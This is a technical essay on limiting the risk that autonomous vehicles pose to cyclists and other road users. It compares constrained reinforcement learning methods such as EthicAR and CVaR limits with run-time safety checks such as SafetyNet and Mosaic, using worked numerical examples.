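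An engineer combining RSS with a risk limit has to find out how often people break RSS's assumptions. If cyclists leave their expected half-metre in one pass in 1,000, half of those deviations lead to a collision and the harm is 0.25, the remaining risk is 0.000125 per pass. Deviations are easier to count than collisions because they are far more common. About 3,000 independent passes without a deviation would support a rate below 1 in 1,000, although cyclists recorded beside human drivers may ride differently beside an AV.

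## Training a learned policy to respect a risk limit

A learned policy usually outputs one action, not a list of trajectories to filter, so a developer who wants the AV to stay behind the cyclist has to shape what the policy learns. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error in a simulator, the developer can give the policy a budget for risk.

### A budget and a price

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to other states, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget η for the total cost. The task is to find the policy π that solves

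maximise J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to D(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ η

where r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t. E is the average over all the drives that could result from the policy. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

The most common algorithm for this problem, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like a price for risk:

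maximise over π and minimise over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ (D(π) − η)

In training, the program alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price with a small step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (D(π) − η))

The price rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy stays below it.

Suppose the policy faces only one situation, a cyclist ahead. A close pass earns a reward of 5 with a risk score of 1.0, staying behind earns 3 with a risk score of 0.2, and the limit is 0.6. The penalty weight on risk starts at 0, so the policy always passes and exceeds the limit by 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.04 per round. After 63 rounds it is 2.52, and staying behind is slightly better (3 − 2.52 × 0.2 ≈ 2.50, against 5 − 2.52 × 1.0 = 2.48). The policy now stays behind, its risk score falls to 0.2, and the weight starts to drop.

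The best policy within this budget passes the cyclist half the time, which gives an average risk of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The matching penalty per unit of risk is 2.5, which makes both actions equally good. A budget can therefore lead to a policy that chooses at random. Such a policy may pass one cyclist closely but not another in an identical situation, and nobody could give the first cyclist a reason for the difference.

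With the multiplier fixed at 2.5, the policy maximises the reward minus 2.5 times the cost. A developer who knew the right multiplier could build it into the reward as a penalty, so the main benefit of learning it is that nobody has to guess. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) sets no budget and instead maximises a weighted sum of a base term for safety (weight 0.3) and a term learned from people's judgements (weight 0.7). A weighted sum can't enforce hard constraints, although the paper describes the base term as encoding "hard safety constraints". A manoeuvre with a base score of −10 and a learned score of +5 has a total of 0.5, so the policy would prefer it to one that scores zero on both.

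### How EthicAR learns from risk

Li and Okhrin built EthicAR around a budget. The cost of each step uses the same three terms as the Munich planner's risk cost: the average risk J_B, the average difference in risk J_E and the greatest possible harm J_M. In what they call the ethical mode, it is

c = 3.33 J_B + 3.33 J_E + 3.33 J_M

In the selfish mode, the cost is ten times the AV's own collision risk, averaged over the other road users. Neither mode has an equivalent of R_max, the limit on each person's risk.

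The reward favours speed and progress and penalises jerky driving. The agent also gets 25 points for reaching its destination, and loses 15 for leaving the road, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Even an agent trained on the reward alone therefore learns to avoid crashes, but it loses no points for a near miss.

Li and Okhrin assume that a separate system perceives the surroundings accurately. The agent receives the AV's speed and position on the road, the next two waypoints, and the relative positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and of four pedestrians or cyclists. An LSTM, a network with memory, lets the agent also use earlier observations. The agent outputs a planning time, a sideways offset and a speed. A conventional planner turns these into a smooth trajectory, and conventional controllers steer and accelerate the AV.

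Forecasts of where other road users will go are used only to compute the cost. The agent doesn't receive them, so it has to learn from experience which situations are risky. For pedestrians and cyclists, the program replaces the forecast with their recorded paths plus noise. This matters less for a policy than for a planner, because a policy doesn't need the cost after training. A more serious problem is that a recorded cyclist never swerves because a car comes close, so the agent can't learn about that danger.

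Li and Okhrin also list only one harm curve in their settings, whereas the TUM planner has a separate curve for people without a protective shell. If EthicAR uses the one listed curve for everyone, a cyclist gets the same harm value as a driver whose velocity changes by the same amount. The estimate still rises with the cyclist's greater change in velocity, but it doesn't account for the missing shell.

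Risk costs are close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes. An agent of this type stores its experience and trains on samples from the store, so uniform sampling would rarely pick a spike. EthicAR gives each stored step a priority instead:

p = w_r |δ_r| + w_c |δ_c|

Here δ_r and δ_c are the errors in the agent's predictions of future reward and future cost. The weights add up to 1 and shift towards the larger error, but each stays between 1/6 and 5/6. An ordinary moment with a reward error of 0.2 and a cost error of 0.01 has a priority of about 0.17. A dangerous moment with the same reward error but a cost error of 2.0 has a priority of 1.7, so the program samples it up to ten times as often.

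The method favours surprising steps rather than risky ones, so a dangerous step loses priority once the agent predicts its cost correctly. In each update, the program also reduces the influence of steps that it samples often, and this correction becomes stronger as training goes on. The agent thus learns about rare dangers sooner, but the budget still applies to their average cost at the rate they occur.

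### EthicAR's results

Li and Okhrin trained the agents in the simulator MetaDrive on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from six US cities. Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps, or about 42 hours of driving at a tenth of a second per step. Li and Okhrin repeated the training with different random seeds and tested the agents on 75 held-out scenarios, with budgets of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0.

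| EthicAR | Budget 0.6 | Budget 0.75 | Budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to others, ethical mode | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Risk to others, selfish mode | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Risk to the AV, ethical mode | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Risk to the AV, selfish mode | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.025 |

An agent trained on the reward alone had a risk of 0.398 for others and 0.082 for the AV. In the ethical mode with a budget of 0.6, the risk was 82 per cent lower for others and 65 per cent lower for the AV. The risk to others in this mode falls with each reduction in the budget.

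Li and Okhrin write that risk falls with the budget in both modes, but their figures for the selfish mode contradict this. When they cut the budget from 1.0 to 0.75, the risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157, before falling to 0.099 at a budget of 0.6. The AV's own risk, the only risk that counts towards the selfish budget, was lowest at the loosest budget. A developer could hardly use the budget to set a level of risk if tightening it can increase the risk.

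EthicAR also concludes that protecting others makes the AV itself safer. The table supports this at budgets of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 the selfish agent had the lower risk. In the planners of Geisslinger and of Tolksdorf and colleagues, considering other people raised the AV's own risk. EthicAR may differ because its ethical and selfish modes calculate cost differently, so the same budget isn't equally strict in both. The ethical cost includes the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely the collision, so the same driving may use up more of the budget. If so, the ethical agent was safer for its own occupants mainly because it could take less risk overall.

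The figures can hardly be average chances of serious injury. With the harm curve in Li and Okhrin's settings, even a side impact that is certain to happen and changes someone's velocity by 20 m/s has a risk of only 0.34, below the 0.398 for the agent without risk costs. Li and Okhrin may have averaged the peak risk from each drive or added up the risks to several people, but they don't say which. It seems best to treat the figures as an index for comparing agents.

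Li and Okhrin also tested agents that lacked one part of the design. When they put the ethical cost into the reward as a fixed penalty instead of setting a budget, the risk to others was 0.158. The penalty alone achieved almost three-quarters of the reduction, and a larger one might have achieved more. At a budget of 0.6, the risk to others was 0.165 without prioritised sampling and 0.213 without the memory network, both higher than with the fixed penalty. During training with a budget of 1.0, only the complete agent ended up within the budget. A budget evidently helps little if the agent doesn't learn enough about rare costs to stay within it.

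One of the four scenarios described in detail closely resembles the cyclist example, with dense traffic in the oncoming lane. The agent without risk costs steered to the side and overtook with a very small gap, and the agents without prioritised sampling or memory attempted similar passes. EthicAR stayed behind, and the risk it posed to others never exceeded 0.1.

It is less clear why the agent stays behind the cyclist. EthicAR's collision estimate is zero unless the expected outlines overlap, so a close pass that leaves a small gap adds nothing to the cyclist's estimated risk. The agent may stay back because of possible collisions with oncoming cars, or because of the greatest-harm term, which ignores probability and so penalizes driving fast near anyone. An agent that stays behind for these reasons might still pass a cyclist closely on an empty road.

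A November 2025 revision of *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reports 25 to 45 per cent fewer conflicts at a matched rate of task success, with comfort within 5 per cent, over two benchmarks and five random seeds. Conflicts are easier to interpret than the risk index, and a result over five seeds is less likely to be due to chance. Like the earlier figures, this result describes the policy's driving on average.

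### From a personal limit to an average

The TUM filter compares one person's risk on one trajectory with the limit, while EthicAR's budget applies to a single number that combines everyone's risk. In the close pass, the cyclist has a risk of 0.0015, but the average over the three road users is 0.00057, so a budget that allowed an average of 0.001 would permit the pass. The equality and greatest-harm terms make the combined number somewhat more sensitive to who bears the risk, but a low value in one term can offset a high value in another.

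Averaging also makes the cyclist's risk count for less on a crowded street, as it does in the TUM planner's cost function, and EthicAR has no per-person risk limit to correct this.

Discounting also reduces the weight of later risks. With a common discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a risk counts for 37 per cent of its value after ten seconds and 5 per cent after thirty. Taken literally, the budget protects a cyclist near the end of a drive much less than one near the start.

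Even without discounting, an average can hide what happens to one person. Suppose a policy meets ten cyclists. It stays behind nine of them, at a risk of 0.00008 each, and passes the tenth closely at 0.0015. The average is

(9 × 0.00008 + 0.0015) / 10 ≈ 0.00022

This is less than a quarter of a budget of 0.001, but the tenth cyclist faces a risk of 0.0015, above a personal limit of 0.001. The policy could pass 64 of every 100 cyclists this closely and still meet the budget.

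The policy also would not choose the 64 at random. To maximise reward, it uses its risk budget where it gains the most time, which means passing the slowest cyclists. If these are mostly children and older people, they bear most of the risk, and the policy still earns a high reward in training.

After training, the multiplier has no effect, and nothing in the policy rejects a dangerous trajectory. In EthicAR's tests with a budget of 0.6, the average risk to others was 0.071, but the ethical agent had three isolated cases in which that risk exceeded 0.25 while the AV was less than two seconds from a collision. The budget also applies to an average over the training scenarios, so the same policy may exceed it in a city with twice as many cyclists.

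*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness in general terms, noting that an agent may violate a constraint at particular steps while its total cost stays within the budget. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider the probability of unsafe states under expected-cost constraints still too high for driving, so they add a short-term constraint to the long-term one.

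### Separate budgets for classes and people

The simplest repair is to split the cost by class and give each class its own budget and price:

D_k(π) ≤ η_k, with a multiplier λ_k for each class k

If the policy exceeds only the risk limit for cyclists, training raises only the penalty for risk to cyclists. The AV then learns to give cyclists more room without becoming slower on a motorway. The developer can also set a stricter limit for people outside the AV than for its occupants. Li and Okhrin suggest giving vulnerable road users extra weight in the cost function, but this only increases the penalty for risk to them and doesn't limit that risk.

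*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) presents a method for training under several constraints, so class budgets are technically feasible. They work best for classes that appear often. If wheelchair users appear in 3 of 1,300 scenarios, their measured risk depends on a few moments, and the penalty weight may swing widely or hardly change. Each budget still limits only the average risk within its class, so in the example with ten cyclists, a separate cyclist budget would not protect the tenth.

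A separate risk limit for each person is hard to train because each limit's multiplier needs many updates to reach the right value, and a cyclist in a recording is in view for only a few seconds. The number of people also changes from moment to moment, while many policy networks have a fixed number of inputs. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting problems. If there are more road users than inputs, the policy gets no information about the rest, and if there are fewer, the spare inputs carry no information. The policy's decision may also change when two cyclists swap places in the input list, even though the scene is the same.

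EthicAR has four inputs for pedestrians and cyclists, so if twelve children are crossing the road, the policy receives no information about eight of them. The cost may still include the risk to all twelve, which would penalize the agent for risks it can't detect. The agent can only learn from this to be more cautious in general, or whenever all four inputs are in use.

Leng and colleagues use an attention mechanism, a type of network that processes every surrounding vehicle with the same parameters and learns which ones matter most for the AV's decision. It accepts any number of vehicles, and their order does not affect the result. Their safety cost is still a single number for the whole scene. A network of this kind could instead predict a separate future cost for each road user, which the developer could compare with that road user's own limit. The predictions would probably be least accurate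 for people who are rare in the training data, such as wheelchair users, so the limits would protect them least reliably.

The more limits there are, the more often the policy can't meet all of them. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) studies this problem for policies that imitate an expert driver. In its example, a pedestrian appears late, and the car can either stay within its acceleration limit for comfort or brake hard enough to avoid the pedestrian. Leaving such demonstrations out would remove examples of expert behaviour in critical moments from the training data, so the paper keeps them and ranks the pedestrian constraint above the comfort constraint.

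If the policy can never meet a constraint, an ordinary multiplier grows without bound, and the policy ends up optimizing for almost nothing else. The TUM fallback has a similar effect, but only until a candidate meets the limit again. Because a single multiplier applies to every situation, unavoidable danger in a few scenarios can make the policy overly cautious everywhere. Ranking the constraints solves this when one concerns comfort and the other a person's safety. Ranking two people is much harder, and the German and EU rules forbid ranking them by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable.

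### Limiting the risk to the worst-off person

A developer can avoid separate prices by defining the cost as the amount by which the highest individual risk exceeds the limit:

c = max(0, max over i of R_i − R_max)

With R_max at 0.001, this cost is 0.0005 for the close pass and 0 for the wide pass and for staying behind. It is a single number regardless of how many people are present. If the budget is zero, the policy may not put anyone above the limit at any step, because costs that can't be negative add up to zero only if each one is zero. A zero budget is the closest equivalent of the TUM filter in training.

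A budget of zero is also hard to learn. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that budget methods often fail to eliminate violations because the policy has less to learn from as violations become rare. And because measured violations can't fall below zero, the penalty weight can never decrease. Every violation, even an unavoidable one, raises it permanently, and the AV may end up never overtaking anyone. A small positive budget avoids this, but it again limits only the average, so the policy can exceed the limit for some road users if it does so rarely enough.

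Another approach replaces the single penalty weight on risk with one that varies with the situation. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method called Feasible Actor Critic, which uses a multiplier λ(s) as the weight for each state s. The weight can then be zero on an empty road and high beside a cyclist, and unavoidable danger in one place need not make the policy overly cautious elsewhere. However, a second network has to learn these weights, and it has little data for situations that are rare in training.

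Using a separate penalty weight for each situation prevents the policy from offsetting a close pass on one street with careful driving on another. But the risk in each situation is still averaged over what may happen next, so it can be low even if the situation occasionally puts someone in great danger.

### Limiting the tail

To catch rare outcomes of this kind, a developer can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as

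CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≥ F⁻¹(1 − α)]

where X is the cost and F⁻¹(1 − α) is the level that only a share α of outcomes exceeds. Suppose a policy has 100 encounters with cyclists, 95 at a risk of 0.00008 and 5 at 0.004. The average is about 0.0003, well within a budget of 0.001. The CVaR at 5 per cent is the average of the five worst encounters, 0.004, so the policy fails a CVaR limit of 0.001.

A policy that meets this limit puts at most 5 per cent of cyclists above a risk of 0.001, because the average risk of the worst 5 per cent can't be lower than the lowest risk among them. This is much stronger than what an ordinary budget guarantees, though it still doesn't protect every individual. A smaller α brings the limit closer to a guarantee for each cyclist, but even fewer encounters then provide information about it.

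The result depends on what X measures. Researchers usually apply CVaR to the total cost of a drive. One drive might expose a single cyclist to a risk of 0.0015, and another might follow 40 cyclists in turn and expose each to 0.00008, for a total of 0.0032. The second drive has the higher total, so a tail limit would push the policy to change its behavior there, although only the first drive put a cyclist over their individual limit. To protect individuals, a developer has to calculate CVaR over encounters rather than drives.

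Existing algorithms need only moderate changes to train a policy that respects a risk limit. *Optimistic Exploration* describes Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, which replaces the expected cost with its CVaR and belongs to the same family of algorithms as EthicAR. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests limiting the CVaR of a robot's cumulative collision risk.

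The main difficulty is data. A basic method that optimises the worst 5 per cent of drives learns from only 5 drives in 100. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second learning signal that uses all the drives, and reports much better results from the same amount of data in test problems where one can verify whether a policy avoids risk. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) enforces a tail limit using only one trajectory per update. Neither method can supply dangerous encounters that are missing from the training scenarios, and 42 hours of driving may contain very few.

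### What other driving policies limit

*Brain-SAD* (2026) distinguishes soft constraints, which limit accumulated cost, from hard constraints, which apply at each step. EthicAR uses a soft constraint. Two other methods from 2025 are closer to a limit at each step, and a third, by Hu, Hu and colleagues, limits a different quantity.

Their method, GTR2L, predicts several steps ahead how nearby vehicles will react to the AV and to each other. It then limits the expected value of what they call potential risk:

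f = β ĉ + (1 − β) σ̂

where ĉ is the predicted cost and σ̂ the uncertainty of the prediction, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0.5, a predictable vehicle very close to the AV (predicted cost 0.4, uncertainty 0.1) has the same potential risk as an erratic one further away (0.1 and 0.4), namely 0.25.

This avoids a weakness of the TUM collision probability, which can fall when a forecast becomes very wide. In GTR2L, more uncertainty always means more risk. But f is no longer a probability of injury, so nobody could derive its limit from the yearly risk that a cyclist may reasonably face. GTR2L also looks fewer steps ahead when it is uncertain, to keep prediction errors from building up, so it might miss a danger just beyond that point. Hu and colleagues report that GTR2L had a higher success rate and fewer collisions in simulated traffic than other learning methods and human drivers.

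*Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (Fan et al., 2025) assigns such low values to unsafe actions that the policy avoids them. The agent estimates whether each action can lead to an unsafe state, and it trains more often on moments where this estimate was wrong. EthicAR's sampling follows a similar idea, but Fan et al. use it to learn which actions to rule out rather than to keep within a budget. They report near-maximal safety on driving and control tasks.

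| Method | What it limits | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | Total discounted cost of everyone's combined risk | One person's high risk, or one bad trajectory |
| GTR2L | Expected predicted cost plus uncertainty, a few steps ahead | A bad situation that milder ones offset |
| Fan et al. | Actions that can lead to an unsafe state | Dangers that the learned estimate misses |
| Leng and colleagues | Predicted future cost of the action in the current situation | An unlikely but severe outcome |

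None of these methods has a separate limit for each road user. Leng and colleagues' method would probably be the easiest to adapt, because it already compares the predicted cost of each action with a threshold and can handle any number of vehicles. It trains two networks to predict the cost and uses the higher prediction, which makes an underestimate less likely. In simulations of intersections without traffic lights, it had fewer collisions than the baseline algorithms.

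If the predicted cost exceeds the threshold, the program changes the action in small steps that each lower the predicted cost. The policy has already learned to choose actions with a predicted cost close to the threshold, because the program could otherwise need hundreds of steps to reach an acceptable action. To save time, the program stops after a maximum number of steps, even if the predicted cost is still above the threshold.

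## Checking a learned planner's trajectories against the limit while driving

Leng and colleagues' method corrects the policy's actions while the car drives, but it evaluates them with the same cost networks used to train the policy. A run-time check is a separate component, so an engineer can add it to a policy that somebody else trained. The check estimates the risk that the policy's proposed trajectory poses to each road user. If the risk to any of them exceeds R_max, the check replaces the trajectory. Otherwise, the vehicle executes it.

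The idea is older than learned driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs the system and a verified baseline controller takes over when something threatens safety. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) splits a safety filter into a monitor, which measures how far a proposed action stays from an unsafe state, a fallback policy, and a scheme for intervening. With a risk limit, the monitor could calculate the margin

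m(u) = R_max − max over i of R_i(u)

If R_max is 0.001, the close pass (A) has a margin of 0.001 − 0.0015 = −0.0005, so the check has to intervene. Staying behind (C) has a margin of 0.00092.

The main tests of this architecture check for predicted collisions, short distances and broken traffic rules rather than each person's risk, so they are better evidence for run-time checks in general than for R_max.

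### A rule-based layer in San Francisco

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) put a check of this kind on a real car. The researchers trained a planner to imitate 300 hours of expert driving and added a rule-based layer that checked whether each trajectory was physically feasible for the car, obeyed the traffic rules and kept clear of the predicted positions of other road users. If a trajectory failed, the layer generated candidates that kept the car's speed, kept its distance or made an emergency stop. It tested them the same way and chose the one closest to the rejected plan.

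| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented about 95 per cent of the collisions but made the driving more passive. A collision here includes coming within 5 centimetres of a road boundary or another road user. Many would therefore injure nobody, but one every 217 miles would still be far too many for a driverless car.

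Many of the planner's errors, such as cutting corners and treating large vehicles as if they were about the same size as others, were easy to catch with a rule. The rule-based layer also kept collisions close to zero for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that even immature planners can be deployed safely. That conclusion goes too far, because the simulated road users kept to their recorded paths and could adjust only their speed.

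The layer also missed some dangers. In one simulated case, the latest plan passed the tests but left the car without a good alternative. The car was driving close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not keep a comfortable distance.

The fallback layer controlled the car for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time on more than 150 miles of public roads in San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. That is nearly five minutes in every hour, so engineers have to test how well the layer drives as well as when it takes over.

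### Replacing a rejected trajectory

SafetyNet's way of choosing a replacement can be combined with a risk limit:

minimise ‖τ − τ₀‖, subject to max over i of R_i(τ) ≤ R_max

where τ₀ is the policy's proposal and τ the trajectory that the car will follow. The replacement stays close to what the policy intended, which makes the ride smoother and the next proposal more likely to fit.

With a sideways standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the car must leave the cyclist a gap of 1.06 metres to keep the collision probability at the allowed 0.004. The policy proposed 1.0 metre, so the nearest acceptable trajectory moves the car only 6 centimetres further from the cyclist, provided the other road users' risks also stay within the limit. The cyclist's estimated risk is then exactly at the limit, and if the estimate is too low, the true risk exceeds it. An engineer could avoid this by requiring replacement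 trajectories to meet a stricter limit than proposed ones, or by choosing among the acceptable trajectories by total cost, as the TUM planner does.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, apply the same principle to the final driving command instead of the trajectory. A command has two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake, where 1 is full throttle and −1 full braking. Five rules set bounds on these numbers, and the guard executes the nearest command within the bounds. Several of the rules start from the highest speed at which the car could still stop in the distance d:

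v_stop = √(2 a d)

bound = (v_stop − v) / v_comfort, cut off at −1 and 1

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead, the car is travelling at 10 m/s, and the rule uses a braking deceleration of 4 m/s². Then v_stop is 8.9 m/s. With v_comfort at 5 m/s, the bound is about −0.2. If the policy outputs a throttle of 0.4, the guard brakes gently instead.

They tested the guard on TFv6, a learned driving policy, in simulated scenarios with unfamiliar objects and layouts. Over 100 routes with three random seeds each, the share of runs with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent, or from about 19 of the 300 runs to 9. Collisions with other vehicles fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent. The share of routes that the car completed cleanly rose from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent, although this compares the group's own run with the policy's published leaderboard entry. The car also drove too slowly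 on 92.0 per cent of routes, up from 72.3.

This guard probably wouldn't stop a close pass of a cyclist. Its collision rule reacts only to obstacles within a corridor around the planned path, and the corridor narrows when the policy plans to steer around an obstacle, so that the guard doesn't block the manoeuvre. A limit on the cyclist's risk would still apply during such a pass.

Another scheme blends the policy's command with the fallback's. In one example from *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, the filter mixes in a braking command at a fixed ratio once the room left for stopping falls below a threshold. An equal mix of a throttle of 0.4 and full braking (−1) gives −0.3. Blending works for braking but can fail for steering. Blending a wide pass around a cyclist with staying behind leaves the car only partly out of its lane and still closing on the cyclist,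 which may be worse than either maneuver.

Switching completely to a rule-based planner avoids such mixtures, and engineers can test that planner on its own. But the switch may be abrupt, and the rule-based planner has to handle whatever position the learned policy has left the car in.

### One proposal or several

If the policy proposes only one trajectory, the check can only accept or replace it. If the policy proposes several, the car may be able to keep a learned plan even when the first choice fails. But samples from the same policy are not independent, so if the policy has missed a cyclist, all of the trajectories may pass too closely.

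*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule-based planner with one built around a learned model. A shared verifier rejects any plan that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds if everyone else kept a constant velocity. A scoring function then picks the better of the plans that pass, and if neither does, the car makes an emergency stop.

On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, the shared check reduced at-fault collisions from 25 with either planner alone to 16. Both planners already had a similar check that worked only at low speed, so the reduction reflects a stricter check and harder emergency braking. On interPlan, a test with unusual and highly interactive scenes, the combination scored 54.1 points, while the better planner alone scored 44.1. Le Large and colleagues attribute the safety gain to the shared check and the better overall driving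 to the choice between planners.

The verifier would have to be replaced to check a limit for each road user. Its constant-velocity forecast includes no uncertainty about where a cyclist will be, so passing at 1 metre counts as no collision, just like passing at 1.9 metres. The verifier also ignores collisions for which the AV would not be at fault, whereas R_max limits the risk to each person regardless of fault.

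Another weakness of the scoring function is that it measures a predicted collision by the overlap between the two outlines, divided by the area of the AV. A car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres covers 8.1 square metres and a cyclist about 1.1. If the formula is taken literally, a forecast with the cyclist's outline entirely inside the car's would lower the collision score only from 1 to about 0.87. The verifier rejects such a plan if the collision is less than two seconds away, and a separate term penalises a short time to collision, but neither accounts for how badly the cyclist would be hurt.

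### Errors that the policy and the check share

A run-time check is most useful when it fails at different times from the policy. The probability that the car executes an unacceptable trajectory is

P(executed) = P(proposed) × P(missed | proposed)

Suppose the policy proposes one in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and the check misses 1 per cent of them. The car then executes one in 100,000 encounters. Now suppose that half of the policy's errors occur because the perception system hasn't detected the cyclist. If the check uses the same detections, it misses all of those, and the rate is

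0.001 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005

That is about one in 2,000 encounters, fifty times as many. Testing the check on randomly chosen bad trajectories would still show a 1 per cent miss rate. To find the shared errors, engineers have to test the check on the trajectories the policy gets wrong.

Using the same model to train the policy and check its actions is common because it saves computing time. Hu and colleagues explain that in GTR2L, the world model that guides the policy's training also estimates the risk of each action while the car drives. The agent changes its decision if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If the model wrongly rates narrow gaps as safe, the policy learns to use them and the check approves them.

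The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues takes its object detections and scene map from the policy's own network, but it also uses radar data directly and treats any solid object on the path as an obstacle. This partial independence helped when the policy mistook a painted wall for open road. *AutoAgent0* (2026) warns that learned policies may miss safety-critical road users and gives its rule-based verifier evidence from additional perception tools.

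A fully independent check needs its own detection and forecasting, and ideally its own sensors. It also raises false alarms. If it wrongly rejects one plan in 10,000 and runs ten times a second, the car brakes or swerves unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. Concern about false alarms led Uber to delay emergency braking in the car that crashed in Tempe.

Some monitors check for other signs of error. The overview in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) includes detectors for unfamiliar input and probes of a network's internal activity. The paper's own monitor tests whether a driving model's trajectory matches the model's written reasoning about the manoeuvre. This test can expose confusion, but it would miss a dangerously close pass that the model described in its reasoning and then carried out.

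### When braking also exceeds the limit

In Mosaic, the emergency stop is the last resort and doesn't have to pass the check. It slows the car in a straight line at 8 m/s², so from 15 m/s the car stops in about 14 metres, about half the distance the two planners' original emergency braking would need. But on a bend with a 100-metre radius, the car would drift about a metre sideways over that distance, possibly towards a cyclist or into the oncoming lane.

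Stopping can also be the most dangerous choice. Suppose the AV is beside the cyclist in a wide pass when an oncoming car appears. Braking on the spot would expose the oncoming driver to a risk of 0.02. Dropping back would expose no one to more than 0.006, and completing the pass would expose no one to more than 0.004. All three options exceed a limit of 0.001, and an automatic emergency stop would create the highest risk. The fallback should therefore compare the risk of braking with the risks of the other options, as the TUM rule does.

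Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe a similar situation. The policy steers into the oncoming lane, no allowed command remains, and the guard stops the car. The benchmark records a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road, a car standing in the oncoming lane could still cause a collision.

Braking can also shift risk to people behind. The filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* brakes earlier or harder when confidence in the policy is lower. Its guarantee relies on earlier or harder braking never reducing the stopping margin. This holds for the room ahead, but harder braking leaves a motorcyclist following closely with less room to stop. The guarantee holds only while the assumptions about the operating conditions do, so those assumptions have to cover the traffic behind.

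It is better to reject plans that could lead to such a situation. The check can require that the AV still has a fallback within the limit after the next step. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback policies in parallel, selects one whose predicted path meets the safety constraints and changes the original command as little as possible. For overtaking, the library could include dropping back, completing the pass and braking in the lane. Before the AV draws level with the cyclist, dropping back may be the only acceptable fallback. Later, the AV may have to be able to finish the pass. If the oncoming car arrives in the third second, a two-second forecast is too short to confirm that the AV can do so.

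### How quickly the check has to finish

If the policy makes ten plans a second, checking a plan and finding any replacement must together take less than a tenth of a second. At 15 m/s, the car travels 1.5 metres further before it can react for every extra tenth of a second the check takes. Checking one proposed trajectory for five road users at twenty moments requires 100 risk estimates, and checking 25 replacement candidates requires 2,500 more.

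Running this check while driving is feasible with simple models. *Policy Library CBF* reports average computing times of milliseconds in simulations and also describes a test on a rover among pedestrians. The slowest case matters more than the average, though, because the check takes longest when there are many road users, which is also when it is most needed. If the check can't finish in time, the car needs a trajectory that has already passed it, such as the rest of the previous plan followed by a stop. However, the forecasts used to check that trajectory will be out of date by the time the car follows it.

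### What happens to the policy after an intervention

A policy learns from situations that arise when it or a human drives, but the check puts the car into different ones. For example, if the policy repeatedly proposes overtaking a cyclist and the check rejects each attempt, the car may stay behind the cyclist, half a lane to the left, alternately braking and accelerating. Human drivers rarely do this. The policy may then propose worse trajectories, which makes the check intervene more often.

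A policy trained by imitation can also learn to stay stopped. In recordings, a car that has been standing still usually remains so for the next moment, and the policy can learn to use its own past speed as a clue. If the check stops the car, the policy may then keep it stopped for a long time. Vitelli and colleagues suspect that more training data did not reduce their planner's passive driving because the planner confused such clues with causes. They attribute the additional passivity when the layer is used to the layer's caution, but their results can't show whether the policy's reaction to earlier interventions contributed.

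Unnecessary interventions hurt performance most where the policy already drives well. On Bench2Drive, a set of familiar scenarios, the guard on TFv6 reduced the share of routes completed successfully from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. Many of the failures may be delays rather than crashes, but a regular road user would notice them.

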